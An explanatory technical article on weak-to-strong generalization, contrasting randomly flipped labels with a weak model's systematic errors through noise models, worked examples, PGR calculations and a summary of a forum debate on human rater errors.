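# Random label noise and real weak-model errors in tests of weak-to-strong generalization

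## The weak-to-strong test and the kinds of wrong label

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model, trained on labels from a less capable model, becomes more accurate than those labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named it and introduced the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were studying how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Developers train current models partly with human ratings, which stop being reliable once a model writes, say, a million lines of code that no rater can follow. Burns and colleagues had no superhuman model to test, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the more capable system.

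### How the test runs

In sentiment classification, for example, the input is a film review and the label is "positive" or "negative". The experimenter first fine-tunes a small pretrained model (continues its training on this one task) using reviews with correct labels. This model, the weak supervisor, then labels a new batch of reviews, and because it is small, some of its labels are wrong. Next, the experimenter fine-tunes a large pretrained model, the student, on only these weak labels. Finally, the experimenter fine-tunes another copy of the large pretrained model on correct labels. The accuracy of this copy is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of how well the large model can do the task.

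The batch has to be fresh because a model can memorise the answers it trained on, which would make its labels for those reviews more accurate than its labels for new ones. Burns and colleagues split each of their 22 language datasets in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. They kept related items, such as two answers to one question, in the same half. They also turned every dataset into a two-way choice with balanced classes, so guessing scores 50%. For chess puzzles, they used 50,000 positions to train the supervisor, another 50,000 for it to label and 5,000 for testing.

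Later work has mostly kept this design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes these steps as the usual pipeline, and *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) applies them to small open GPT-2 and Pythia models, using three sets of only 4,000 examples each.

The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{weak accuracy}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak accuracy}}$$

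Suppose the weak supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student 78% and the ceiling model 90%. The student closes 8 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, so PGR is 8/20 = 0.4. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling model, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

PGR is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes, so it can rank students differently from plain accuracy. In an image-recognition version of the test, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old network with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise simple classifiers built on two newer vision models. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of about 58%. The other was more accurate, at 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only about 42%. PGR is also unreliable when the gap is small. If the supervisor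 scores 88% and the ceiling is 90%, a one-point change in student accuracy moves PGR by 50 percentage points, and one point is well within the noise of many test sets.

When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered around half the performance gap on language tasks. Students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a 2026 Anthropic study, used the same test. Two human researchers spent a week on the best existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with a pair of small open models, and a team of AI agents then raised it to 0.97. Anthropic also released the environment, datasets and baselines, so people and AI agents now actively try to raise PGR, which makes it more important to know what affects it.

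### Why researchers inject noise instead

A common shortcut is to leave out the small model. The experimenter changes some of the correct labels at random and trains the student on the full set.

Injecting random label noise takes less compute than using a weak model, since there is no supervisor to train or run. It also lets an experimenter control accuracy exactly. To get a real supervisor with 70% accuracy, an experimenter has to try different model sizes and training lengths until one lands near the target. With injected noise, the experimenter just sets the fraction of wrong labels to 0.3. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* that most research in the older field of learning from noisy labels also relies on simulated mistakes, because nobody can adjust the amount or type of noise in datasets with real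 human mistakes.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), a survey of the theory, describes randomly flipped labels as a natural benchmark and sets out the classic guarantee for them. If the true rule is among those the learner considers and the flip rate stays below one half, the learner can get arbitrarily close to the true rule given enough examples. The number of examples it needs grows as the flip rate approaches one half. This guarantee gives researchers who want to prove something about students and weak supervisors good reason to start with random flips.

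The small model already stands in for a human supervisor, and random noise stands in for the small model. Whether the noise is a good substitute depends on how the wrong labels relate to the inputs, and the available kinds of noise differ greatly in this respect.

### Four ways to be wrong 30% of the time

In this section, $x$ is the input, $y$ is its true label and $\tilde y$ is the weak label. Each kind of error has a different formula for the probability of $\tilde y$ given $x$ and $y$. The running example is a set of 1,000 film reviews, 500 positive and 500 negative, of which about 300 get the wrong label.

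Under random flips, every label has the same chance $\eta$ of being wrong:

$$P(\tilde y \neq y \mid x, y) = \eta$$

With more than two classes, the label stays correct with probability $1-\eta$, and each of the $K-1$ wrong classes has probability $\eta/(K-1)$. In the film example, $\eta = 0.3$. A clearly positive review is as likely to get the wrong label as a muddled three-star review, and about 150 positive and 150 negative reviews are mislabeled.

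Class-conditional noise lets the chance of an error depend on the true class and on nothing else. The probabilities fit into a table called a transition matrix, $T_{ij} = P(\tilde y = j \mid y = i)$, with one row for each true class and one column for each weak label. Suppose the labelling process is stingy with praise:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row covers negative reviews, 20% of which are labeled "positive". The bottom row covers positive reviews, 40% of which are labeled "negative". The total is 100 + 200 = 300 errors. Among the positive reviews, errors still don't depend on content, so a rave and a muddled review are equally likely to be mislabeled. If both error rates are set to 0.3, the matrix describes random flips again.

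The usual condition for this noise, as Diochnos gives it, is that the two error rates add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, a positive review and a negative review have the same chance of being labeled "positive", so the label carries no information. One rate can exceed one half as long as the sum stays below 1. For example, rates of 5% and 55% would also give 300 errors here.

The transition matrix matters because many correction methods depend on it. A researcher who knows $T$ can adjust the training loss and recover the best classifier from the noisy labels, and there is a whole literature on estimating $T$ when it is unknown. A recent contribution, de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, assumes that the weak label is independent of the input once the true class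 is known, and describes the assumption as standard. (Their matrix has the true classes in the columns. Gu and colleagues put them in the rows, as above. Anyone who reads both has to transpose.)

Instance-dependent errors drop that assumption. The chance of a wrong label is now a function of the input:

$$P(\tilde y \neq y \mid x, y) = \eta(x)$$

The overall error rate is the average of $\eta(x)$ over all inputs. Suppose half of 1,000 reviews are plain and half are mixed or ironic, with error rates of 15% and 45%. The labels then contain 75 + 225 = 300 errors. An error rate that varies with the input is closer to how people make mistakes, since they make more on hard cases. Gu and colleagues also let the error rate depend on the rater, because an expert and a novice err at different rates on the same item.

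Massart noise, the version with the most theory behind it, requires $\eta(x)$ to stay below some fixed bound under one half for every input. If $\eta(x)$ is 0.45 for a review, each label is barely better than a coin toss, but most of a large number of independent labels for that review would still be correct.

A trained model with its weights fixed is the limiting case. It computes a function $f$, and the weak label is just $\tilde y = f(x)$. So

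$$\eta(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) \neq y \\ 0 & \text{if } f(x) = y \end{cases}$$

and no value in between occurs. In the film example, imagine a small model that in effect counts pleasant and unpleasant words. It gets 700 reviews right. It gets the other 300 wrong, and these are the ones that say "not bad at all" or "I wanted so much to love this". Run the random flips again and a different 300 or so reviews come out wrong. Run the small model again and the same 300 do, and no number of repeated labels will outvote the mistake. This is the situation in an ordinary weak-to-strong test. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a theoretical study of how students improve on their supervisors, writes it down in just this form: the weak label is the sign of the output of a fixed, pretrained weak model.

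An $\eta(x)$ of 1 breaks the Massart bound, and a weak model's labels arguably fit none of the standard noise models. In practice, you can't tell from the example's labels alone whether they track sentiment with 300 mistakes or the balance of pleasant and unpleasant words with no mistakes.

The fixed-model case requires a single model to supply all the labels. Gu and colleagues instead train a pool of different models and take each example's label from one of them at random. If four models in a pool of ten mislabel a review, its $\eta(x)$ is 0.4. The labels are then random again, at least for the reviews on which the models disagree.

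Papers use different names for these kinds of noise. Random flips are also called "symmetric noise" or "random classification noise", and class-conditional noise is also called "asymmetric" or "class-dependent noise". The meaning of "noisy not at random" varies too. In an older taxonomy by Frénay and Verleysen, it includes random errors whose probability depends on the input's features. Diochnos calls those errors "noisy at random" and reserves "not at random" for errors that an adversary may choose.

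### Hard and soft labels

The weak labels so far have been hard labels, which give only a class. Most classifiers also give probabilities. The small model might put a probability of 0.62 on "positive", and the experimenter can either round this to "positive" or train the student on the 0.62 itself, which is a soft label. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for their language tasks and hard labels for chess, where the weak label was the supervisor's most likely move.

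Accuracy doesn't measure how confident a wrong label is. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trains on soft labels but, as is standard, counts an answer as correct if the right option gets more than 0.5. A label that gives the wrong option 0.51 therefore counts as one error, the same as a label that gives it 0.99. In training, the 0.51 label gives the student almost no information about which option is right, while the 0.99 label pushes it strongly towards the wrong one.

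When random flips are compared with a real weak model, the flipped labels are hard unless the experimenter softens them. If the weak model's labels stay soft, the two groups of students differ in both the kind of error and the confidence attached to each label, and either could cause a difference in PGR. Rounding the weak model's output before training the students removes this problem.

Gu and colleagues mention drawing the label at random from the model's probabilities as a valid alternative to rounding. This also produces hard labels, but it turns the fixed model into a source of instance-dependent noise and usually makes the labels less accurate than rounding would. For example, a review at 0.62 would get the label "positive" 62% of the time and "negative" 38% of the time.

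### Same accuracy, different students

All four sets of film labels are 70% accurate. If the ceiling is 90% for each, any difference in PGR must come from the student's accuracy. In a hypothetical case, a student trained on the labels with random flips reaches 88%, a PGR of 0.9, while the same model trained on the word-counter's labels reaches only 74%, a PGR of 0.2. Someone who tested only random flips would conclude that weak supervision nearly solves the task. In real experiments, Burns and colleagues found that PGR varied widely between sets of labels that they had matched for accuracy.

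Two sets of labels can be equally accurate and still produce very different students. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a small mathematical example that suggests why. The supervisors predict numbers and are scored by squared error, and the student can represent only some of the possible patterns in the data. In both of the example's cases, the supervisors' average error is 5, divided in the same way between a large component and a small one. In the first case, the large component is a pattern that the student cannot represent, so it drops out in training and the student's error is 3. In the second, the student can represent that pattern, and its error is 6, which is worse than the supervisors' average.

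By this account, how much harm a wrong label does depends as much on the student as on the supervisor, and one student may fully learn an error that another filters out. The proof covers students whose predictions are a linear function of their training labels, such as a simple least-squares classifier on frozen features. It does not cover fully fine-tuned language models, so the evidence for those has to come from experiments.

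## How a student averages out randomly flipped labels

Random flips are the easiest wrong labels for a student to filter out, because they can't be predicted from the input. A student that learns only what can be predicted from the inputs ends up with the right answers if it sees enough labels.

### Why the best classifier stays the same

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ truly belongs to the positive class. A mixed film review might have $p(x) = 0.55$ and a rave 0.99. The best possible classifier, called the Bayes classifier, predicts "positive" whenever $p(x)$ is above one half. Let $\rho$ be the flip rate and, as before, let $\eta(x)$ be the error rate on input $x$.

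A weak label can come out positive in two ways. The true label may be positive and survive, which has probability $(1-\rho)\,p(x)$, or it may be negative and flip, which has probability $\rho\,(1-p(x))$. Adding the two gives

$$P(\tilde y = 1 \mid x) = (1-2\rho)\,p(x) + \rho$$

and subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$P(\tilde y = 1 \mid x) - \tfrac12 = (1-2\rho)\left(p(x) - \tfrac12\right).$$

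If $\rho$ is below one half, $1-2\rho$ is positive, so the noisy probability is above one half exactly when the true one is. At $\rho = 0.3$, the probability of a positive label drops from 0.99 to about 0.70 for the rave and from 0.55 to 0.52 for the muddled review, so positive is still the more likely label for both. A student that fits the noisy probabilities perfectly and answers with the more likely class gives the same answers as the Bayes classifier. Its confidence is too low, at 0.70 for a review that is almost certainly positive, but accuracy doesn't measure confidence.

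The same algebra works for comparing imperfect classifiers. A classifier whose true error rate is $r$ disagrees with a share $\rho + (1-2\rho)r$ of the noisy labels. At $\rho = 0.3$, a classifier with 10% error disagrees with 34% of them and one with 20% error disagrees with 38%, so the better classifier still fits the noisy labels better. Diochnos gives this preserved ordering as the reason a learner can pick whichever rule fits the noisy labels best.

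A student can tolerate more label noise when there are more classes. With $K$ classes and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the correct label remains the most common until the error rate reaches $(K-1)/K$, which is 90% for ten classes. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that below this rate, neural networks converge to the Bayes classifier without any correction for the noise, provided their estimated probabilities approach the true ones as the data grows. The result holds in the limit of unlimited data.

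A less flexible student may not learn the best classifier from randomly flipped labels. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) cites a 2008 result by Long and Servedio that, on some datasets, random flips reduce linear classifiers trained with the usual convex losses to guessing. The algebra shows only that the flips don't change which of all possible classifiers is best, and a linear student may be unable to represent the noisy probabilities that lead to it.

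### When one class flips more often than the other

Under class-conditional noise, let $\rho_0$ be the chance that a negative example gets a positive label and $\rho_1$ the chance that a positive example gets a negative one. Adding up the two routes to a positive label now gives

$$P(\tilde y = 1 \mid x) = (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,p(x) + \rho_0,$$

which crosses one half where

$$p(x) = \frac{\tfrac12 - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}.$$

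With $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.4$, the crossing point is $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. A student that fits these labels perfectly calls a review positive only if the review is more than 80% likely to be positive. It still calls the rave positive, because the rave's noisy probability is about 0.6. A mildly favourable review with $p(x) = 0.7$ has a noisy probability of 0.45, so the student calls it negative and is wrong more often than not. The flipped labels change the student's answer only for reviews with $p(x)$ between 0.5 and 0.8, so the student loses almost no accuracy on a task where nearly every input has a clear answer.

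The student does much worse once either flip rate passes one half. The rates of 5% and 55% from the previous section put the crossing point at $0.45/0.40$, or 1.125. Since no probability can exceed 1, the student would call every review negative, although the labels still carry information. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) accordingly puts the tipping point for class-dependent noise as low as 50%, compared with 90% for uniform noise with ten classes. The shifted threshold also affects nearest-neighbour classifiers, which answer with the majority label among the most similar training examples. *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* points out that the standard version no longer converges on the best classifier under class-dependent noise, however much data it has.

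The noise still preserves the ranking of examples as long as $\rho_0 + \rho_1$ is below 1, because a higher $p(x)$ then always means a higher noisy probability. The student can therefore sort reviews correctly but classify some of them wrongly because its threshold is wrong. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies this to telling gamma rays from other particles, notes that finding the threshold is the only difficulty. In the film example, moving the student's threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 restores the Bayes classifier exactly.

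Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, correct the training loss instead. Write $\ell_1$ for the ordinary loss of a prediction if the label is positive and $\ell_0$ for its loss if the label is negative. Their corrected losses are

$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-\rho_0)\,\ell_1 - \rho_1\,\ell_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}, \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-\rho_1)\,\ell_0 - \rho_0\,\ell_1}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}.$$

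With flip rates of 0.1 for negative reviews and 0.4 for positive ones, the corrected loss is $1.8\,\ell_1 - 0.8\,\ell_0$ for a positive label and $1.2\,\ell_0 - 0.2\,\ell_1$ for a negative label. A truly positive review gets a positive label 60% of the time and a negative one 40% of the time, so the $\ell_0$ terms cancel and the average corrected loss is $\ell_1$, the loss on the correct label. Negative reviews work the same way. The correction requires the usual condition, $\rho_0 + \rho_1 < 1$, and its weights grow without limit as the sum approaches 1. On a synthetic dataset with 40% of labels corrupted, Natarajan and colleagues still reached more than 88% accuracy.

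Most of these techniques require knowing the flip rates, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the bottleneck in applying them. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, estimate the rates from the noisy labels. In the running example, even a review that is certain to be negative has a 10% chance of a positive label, so no review's probability of a positive label can fall below 0.1, and the lowest such probability gives $\rho_0$. Similarly, a review that is certain to be positive gets a positive label only 60% of the time, which gives $\rho_1$. This method requires the data to contain some reviews of each class whose true label is certain. De Juan and colleagues object that one badly estimated probability can distort the whole estimate, and that neural networks often estimate such probabilities badly. They average over a set of confidently classified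 examples instead of relying on the most extreme one.

### Twenty-five votes on each question

A student usually trains on each input once, with one label. A single label isn't enough to estimate how likely each label is for that input after random flipping, so the student has to pool labels across inputs that it treats as similar.

Suppose a student is trained on 1,000 groups of 25 near-identical questions, each with two possible answers, and 30% of the 25,000 labels are wrong. If the student can't tell the questions within a group apart, it gives all 25 the same answer, assumed here to be the group's majority label.

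If the errors are random flips, the number of wrong labels in a group follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.3. The majority is wrong only if at least 13 of the 25 labels are wrong:

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = \sum_{k=13}^{25} \binom{25}{k}\, 0.3^{k}\, 0.7^{25-k} \approx 0.017$$

So the student gets about 17 of the 1,000 groups wrong, which makes it about 98% accurate after training on labels that were 70% accurate. If the ceiling is 100%, PGR is about 0.94.

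Now suppose that all 25 labels are wrong in 300 groups and right in the other 700. The share of wrong labels is still 30%, but the vote in each group is unanimous, so the student learns the wrong answer in all 300 bad groups. Its error stays at 30% and PGR is 0.

A mixture of the two kinds of error gives a PGR in between. Suppose 150 groups are wrong throughout, which accounts for half of the errors, and the other half are scattered at random over the remaining 850 groups. The flip rate in those 850 is then about 18%, and at that rate the majority of 25 labels is almost never wrong. The student reaches about 85% accuracy, a PGR of 0.5. In this example, PGR mostly measures the share of wrong labels that were random.

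The student's features determine which inputs count as near-identical, since real questions don't come in clearly separated groups. A student with good features can, for example, pool labels from reviews that share hardly any words.

### What the noise costs

When each label is flipped with probability $\rho$, the student needs roughly $1/(1-2\rho)^2$ times as many labels to distinguish two classifiers as reliably as it could with unflipped labels. The flips multiply the difference between the classifiers' rates of disagreement with the labels by $1-2\rho$, while the sampling error in those rates shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels.

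| Flip rate | Remaining signal, $1-2\rho$ | Data needed | Clean labels that 10,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times | 6,400 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times | 3,600 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 times | 1,600 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times | 400 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times | 100 |

These figures are rough, and the rule is more reliable for comparing one noisy dataset with another than for comparing noisy data with clean data. On clear-cut questions, for example, one correct label is enough to determine the answer for a whole group, so adding noise to clean data can do more harm than the table suggests. The experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia models described earlier used training sets of 4,000 examples. By this rule, if 30% of those labels were flipped at random, the full set would be about as useful as roughly 640 clean examples.

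Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, give a more general treatment of the signal that remains in noisy labels. They define a "relative signal strength" at each input, which measures how much information the noisy labels there provide about the clean ones, and use it to derive nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the student's excess error.

Averaging is less reliable with fewer labels or a higher flip rate. In groups of five instead of 25, the majority label is wrong 16% of the time at the same flip rate. At a flip rate of 45%, the majority label is wrong about 31% of the time even in groups of 25.

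Memorisation can also prevent a student from averaging out flipped labels. A large network can fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones, and to the extent that it stores labels individually, it doesn't pool them. How much it memorises depends partly on how long it trains. Memorisation isn't inevitable, since the proof by Priebe and colleagues covers some networks with more parameters than training examples.

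On a two-choice task, averaging also favors the wrong label if the flip rate $\rho$ is above one half, because $1-2\rho$ is then negative. With 70% of labels flipped at random, the majority label in a group of 25 is wrong 98% of the time.

### A hundred random labels for every clean one

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of this robustness in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). They took image datasets with correct labels and, for every image, added $\alpha$ more with labels drawn at random from all the classes, so some of the added labels were correct by chance.

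The experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, went up to $\alpha = 100$, or 100 random labels per clean one. On average, 11 of every 101 labels for a given digit were then correct, and each of the nine wrong digits got 10. A small convolutional network trained on these labels still classified 91% of test images correctly, while a perceptron, the simplest network tested, reached about 40%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of small photographs, a larger network exceeded 85% with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, with five random labels per clean one, the correct category was among the network's top five guesses more than 70% of the time.

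Rolnick and colleagues explain a network's tolerance of random label noise by cancellation. A network updates its weights using the average gradient (the direction of change that would reduce its error) over a batch of examples. Gradients from random labels point in many directions and roughly cancel out, while those from the slight surplus of correct labels consistently point one way. Larger batches should therefore reduce the effect of noise, and they did in the researchers' tests. When the researchers simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect on the loss, accuracy stayed level as the noise increased.

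The data requirements fit the squared rule quite well. To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels at $\alpha = 10$ and about 10,000 at $\alpha = 50$. The surplus of correct labels shrinks roughly as $1/\alpha$, so the total number of labels needed should grow as $\alpha^2$ and the number of clean labels in proportion to $\alpha$. Rolnick and colleagues measured slightly faster growth than that.

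Their set-up added noisy labels to a fixed number of clean ones, so the noisiest training sets were also by far the largest, whereas in a weak-to-strong test each wrong label replaces a correct one. They also repeated the same image many times with different labels, much as in the voting example, but this made little difference. In a check with 2,500 clean labels, accuracy was essentially the same when the random labels were attached to new images.

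The student in these experiments only removed label noise. No weak model produced the labels, and the student had no pretraining to draw on. The results can still look like weak-to-strong generalization when measured by PGR. At $\alpha = 100$, the labels are 11% accurate and the student reaches 91%. If the ceiling is 99%, which is typical for such networks on MNIST, PGR is $80/88$, or about 0.91.

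Burns and colleagues hoped that weak labels would draw out abilities that a large model already has from pretraining. A high PGR under random flips doesn't by itself show that this happened, because a student without any relevant pretraining can also recover most of the gap if it has enough data. Pretraining does reduce the number of examples the student needs, because better features let it pool more labels. A high PGR from a small noisy dataset is therefore some evidence about the student's features, but very little about whether the student would reject a mistake that its supervisor makes consistently.

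### The argument over human raters

People who worry about AI risk have argued over the MNIST result because human feedback also contains errors. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and that a system which learns perfectly from their feedback learns those errors too. Zack M. Davis presented the opposing evidence in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a fictional dialogue on the forum LessWrong. An optimistic character asks why biased human ratings should cause more than a small loss of performance if networks can learn digits from twenty noisy labels for every correct one.

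(Davis first wrote "twenty wrong labels", which is impossible with ten digits. If each of the nine wrong digits is rarer than the correct one, wrong labels can outnumber correct ones by at most nine to one. A reader pointed this out and Davis changed "wrong" to "noisy".)

Several commenters replied that random noise is the easiest kind to remove, so the MNIST result shows little about raters. One gave the example of two decks of cards, deck A with only zeros and deck B with only ones, with a third of the cards then swapped between them. If the swaps are random, the best prediction for deck A is always zero, which is also right for the original deck. If every third card is swapped, a good predictor learns the pattern and predicts a one at every third position, so it gets a third of the original deck wrong. The same commenter described a reviewer who gives full marks to code with vulnerabilities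 the reviewer can't see. Training on those marks rewards code that looks secure to the reviewer.

A defender of Davis's point answered that Rolnick and colleagues had also tested biased noise. Those experiments used MNIST with twenty noisy labels per clean one, and the wrong labels for each digit were skewed towards particular other digits, including the ones that networks most often confuse with it. Accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the correct one. The defender argued that consistently mislabelling a share of ones as sevens is surely an error that can be described compactly, and that it did little harm.

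John Wentworth, arguing Yudkowsky's side, replied that the correct digit had remained the most common label throughout. On his reading of the graph, accuracy fell from near 90% to about 50% when the most common wrong digit became as frequent as the correct one, and he expected it to fall to almost zero once the wrong digit became more frequent. The defender objected that accuracy in some of the experiments declined well before any wrong label was as frequent as the correct one, which Wentworth's account doesn't predict. Another commenter suggested that the networks had too little data to average out the noise. That seems right, since Rolnick and colleagues found that networks reached similar accuracy at different noise levels once they had enough data.

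Wentworth has the stronger argument on the narrow question. Rolnick and colleagues state that their wrong labels depend on the true digit but never on the image. Their biased noise is therefore class-conditional, and for clear images the derivation above predicts that it does no lasting harm as long as the correct label remains the most common. But the defender is also right that a regular error can average out, if raters make it on only a minority of similar cases. Yudkowsky's worry applies to inputs on which most of the labels are wrong, and MNIST results can't show how common those are in human feedback.

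Both sides also cited Burns and colleagues. The defender noted that larger students kept doing better when trained on labels from the same supervisor. Wentworth used their graphs for language tasks to estimate roughly where the student's errors came from. The supervisor was right on about 60% of items. The student disagreed with it on about 10% of those, which added 6 percentage points of error, and agreed with it on about 70% of the items the supervisor got wrong, which added 28. By this estimate, 28 of the student's 34 points of error came from repeating the supervisor's mistakes.

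Another commenter objected that this counts every shared mistake as a copied one. Some questions are hard, and two models trained on correct labels would both get many of them wrong. To tell copied mistakes from those both models make because a question is hard, we would need to know how the ceiling model answers the same questions, and the graphs Wentworth used don't show that.

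## How a weak model's errors pass into the student

A weak model's mistakes depend only on the input, so extra data doesn't average them out. Suppose the weak model computes a function $f(x)$ and the student can represent $f$. The student can then fit the weak labels perfectly by copying $f$. With enough labels, a student that fits its training data well gives the same answers as the weak model. Its accuracy then equals the weak model's, so PGR is 0.

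*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) builds this limit into a formula for language models. Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's output probabilities. The model that supplies them is called the teacher, even when it is the weaker of the two. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and some teachers were smaller than their students. In the formula, the student's loss equals the teacher's loss plus a term that shrinks toward zero as the student's size and training data grow. The formula fits the measured losses to within about 1%, but the extra term is always positive, so it can't account for the students that beat their teachers. Still, with enough data or computing power, students trained on real text always overtook students trained on a teacher's outputs.

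### An error floor that more labels can't lower

For a student that fits a weighted sum, the effect of more labels has an exact formula, which Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, derive. The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The true answer is $x^\top\beta$, a weighted sum of those numbers. The supervisor uses slightly wrong weights, $\beta+\delta$, and each of its labels also contains random noise $\xi$ with variance $\tau^2$:

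$$\tilde y = x^\top(\beta+\delta) + \xi.$$

The student fits its own weights to $n$ such labels by least squares. If $n$ is greater than $d+1$, its expected squared error on new inputs, measured against the true answer, is

$$\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta + \frac{\tau^2 d}{n-d-1}.$$

The term $\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta$ is the average of $(x^\top\delta)^2$, the squared error that the supervisor's wrong weights cause. The other term is the error that the noise causes. The formula has this simple form because the student's fitted weights equal $\beta+\delta$ plus a random part that averages to zero. More labels shrink the random part but do not change $\delta$, because the supervisor's labels are based on the weights $\beta+\delta$.

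If $d=100$, $\tau^2=1$ and $\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta=0.2$, then with 1,101 labels the noise term is $100/1000 = 0.1$ and the student's error is 0.3. With 10,101 labels, the noise term falls to 0.01 and the error to 0.21. The 9,000 extra labels remove 90% of the noise term but don't reduce $\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta$.

The weak labels in this example have a squared error of 1.2, of which 1 is random and 0.2 is systematic. The table compares them with labels that have the same total error but a different mix of random and systematic error. PGR here follows the definition in *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses squared error instead of accuracy. The ceiling model has an error of zero.

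| Label error of 1.2 | Student error, 1,101 labels | Student error, 10,101 labels | PGR, 1,101 labels | PGR, 10,101 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1 random, 0.2 systematic | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| All systematic | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

With unlimited labels, PGR equals the random share of the label error, much as in the grouped example. The bottom row corresponds to an ordinary weak-to-strong test, where the weak model is fixed and adds no noise, so $\tau^2=0$ and this student reproduces its supervisor exactly.

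Biased labels can still be worth using when data is scarce. Real outcomes are noisy too, and if their noise has variance $\sigma^2$, a student trained on them has an error of $\sigma^2 d/(n-d-1)$. With $\sigma^2=2$ and the other numbers as before, the supervisor's labels are the better choice only below 601 examples. Sudjianto and Burakov also trained students on real data to predict which of 231,521 credit card complaints to a US regulator would end in monetary relief. A student trained on a simple model's probabilities had the same decision cost as that model, while a student trained on the actual outcomes had a cost 8% lower.

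The student's training loss does not reveal the error floor. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, prove this for small nonlinear networks. In their model, the true answer depends on a hidden factor that the teacher's network lacks, and a single number sets how strongly. As that number rises, the student's error against the true answer rises, but its error against the teacher's labels at each point in training is unchanged, because the missing factor never enters the labels. An experimenter who measured only how well the student matches the teacher would therefore see equal success whatever the number was.

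### The part of an error that the student can represent

In the cases so far, the student could represent everything its supervisor computes. A real student has different features from its supervisor and can learn only the errors that its own features can express. Li and Cai give an exact version of this statement for a student that finds the best least-squares fit within a fixed set of functions.

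Write $f^*$ for the true function and $f = f^* + e$ for the weak model's function, so that $e(x)$ is the weak model's error on input $x$. For any function $h$, let $\|h\|^2$ be the average of $h(x)^2$ over inputs. The weak model's squared error is then $\|e\|^2$. Let $\mathcal S$ be the set of functions the student can represent, such as all weighted sums of its frozen features. Every function $h$ splits into two parts:

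- $Ph$, the function in $\mathcal S$ closest to $h$
- $Qh = h - Ph$, the remainder, which no function in $\mathcal S$ can help to fit

The two parts are uncorrelated, so $\|h\|^2 = \|Ph\|^2 + \|Qh\|^2$, as in Pythagoras's theorem.

Given unlimited correct labels, the student would learn $Pf^*$. Its error would be $A = \|Qf^*\|^2$, the squared-error version of the strong ceiling. Given weak labels, it learns $Pf = Pf^* + Pe$. Subtracting the truth leaves $Pe - Qf^*$, and because these two are uncorrelated,

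$$\text{student error} = A + \|Pe\|^2.$$

The gain over the supervisor is

$$\|e\|^2 - \left(A + \|Pe\|^2\right) = \|Qe\|^2 - A.$$

$Pe$ is the imitable error, which the student copies in full, and $Qe$ is the error it filters out completely. The student also adds an error of its own, $A$, because its features can't express all of the truth. It beats its supervisor only if it filters out more error than $A$.

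The two cases in Li and Cai's earlier example follow from this. The average supervisor error of 5 comes from two supervisors with squared errors of 8 and 2, and $A$ is 2. In the first case, the student can represent the error of 2 but not the error of 8. The imitable error averages 1, so the student's error averages $2+1=3$, which is 2 lower than the supervisors' average. In the second case, the student can represent the error of 8 but not the error of 2, so the imitable error averages 4 and the student's error averages $2+4=6$. PGR is 0.67 in the first case and −0.33 in the second, although the average supervisor error is the same.

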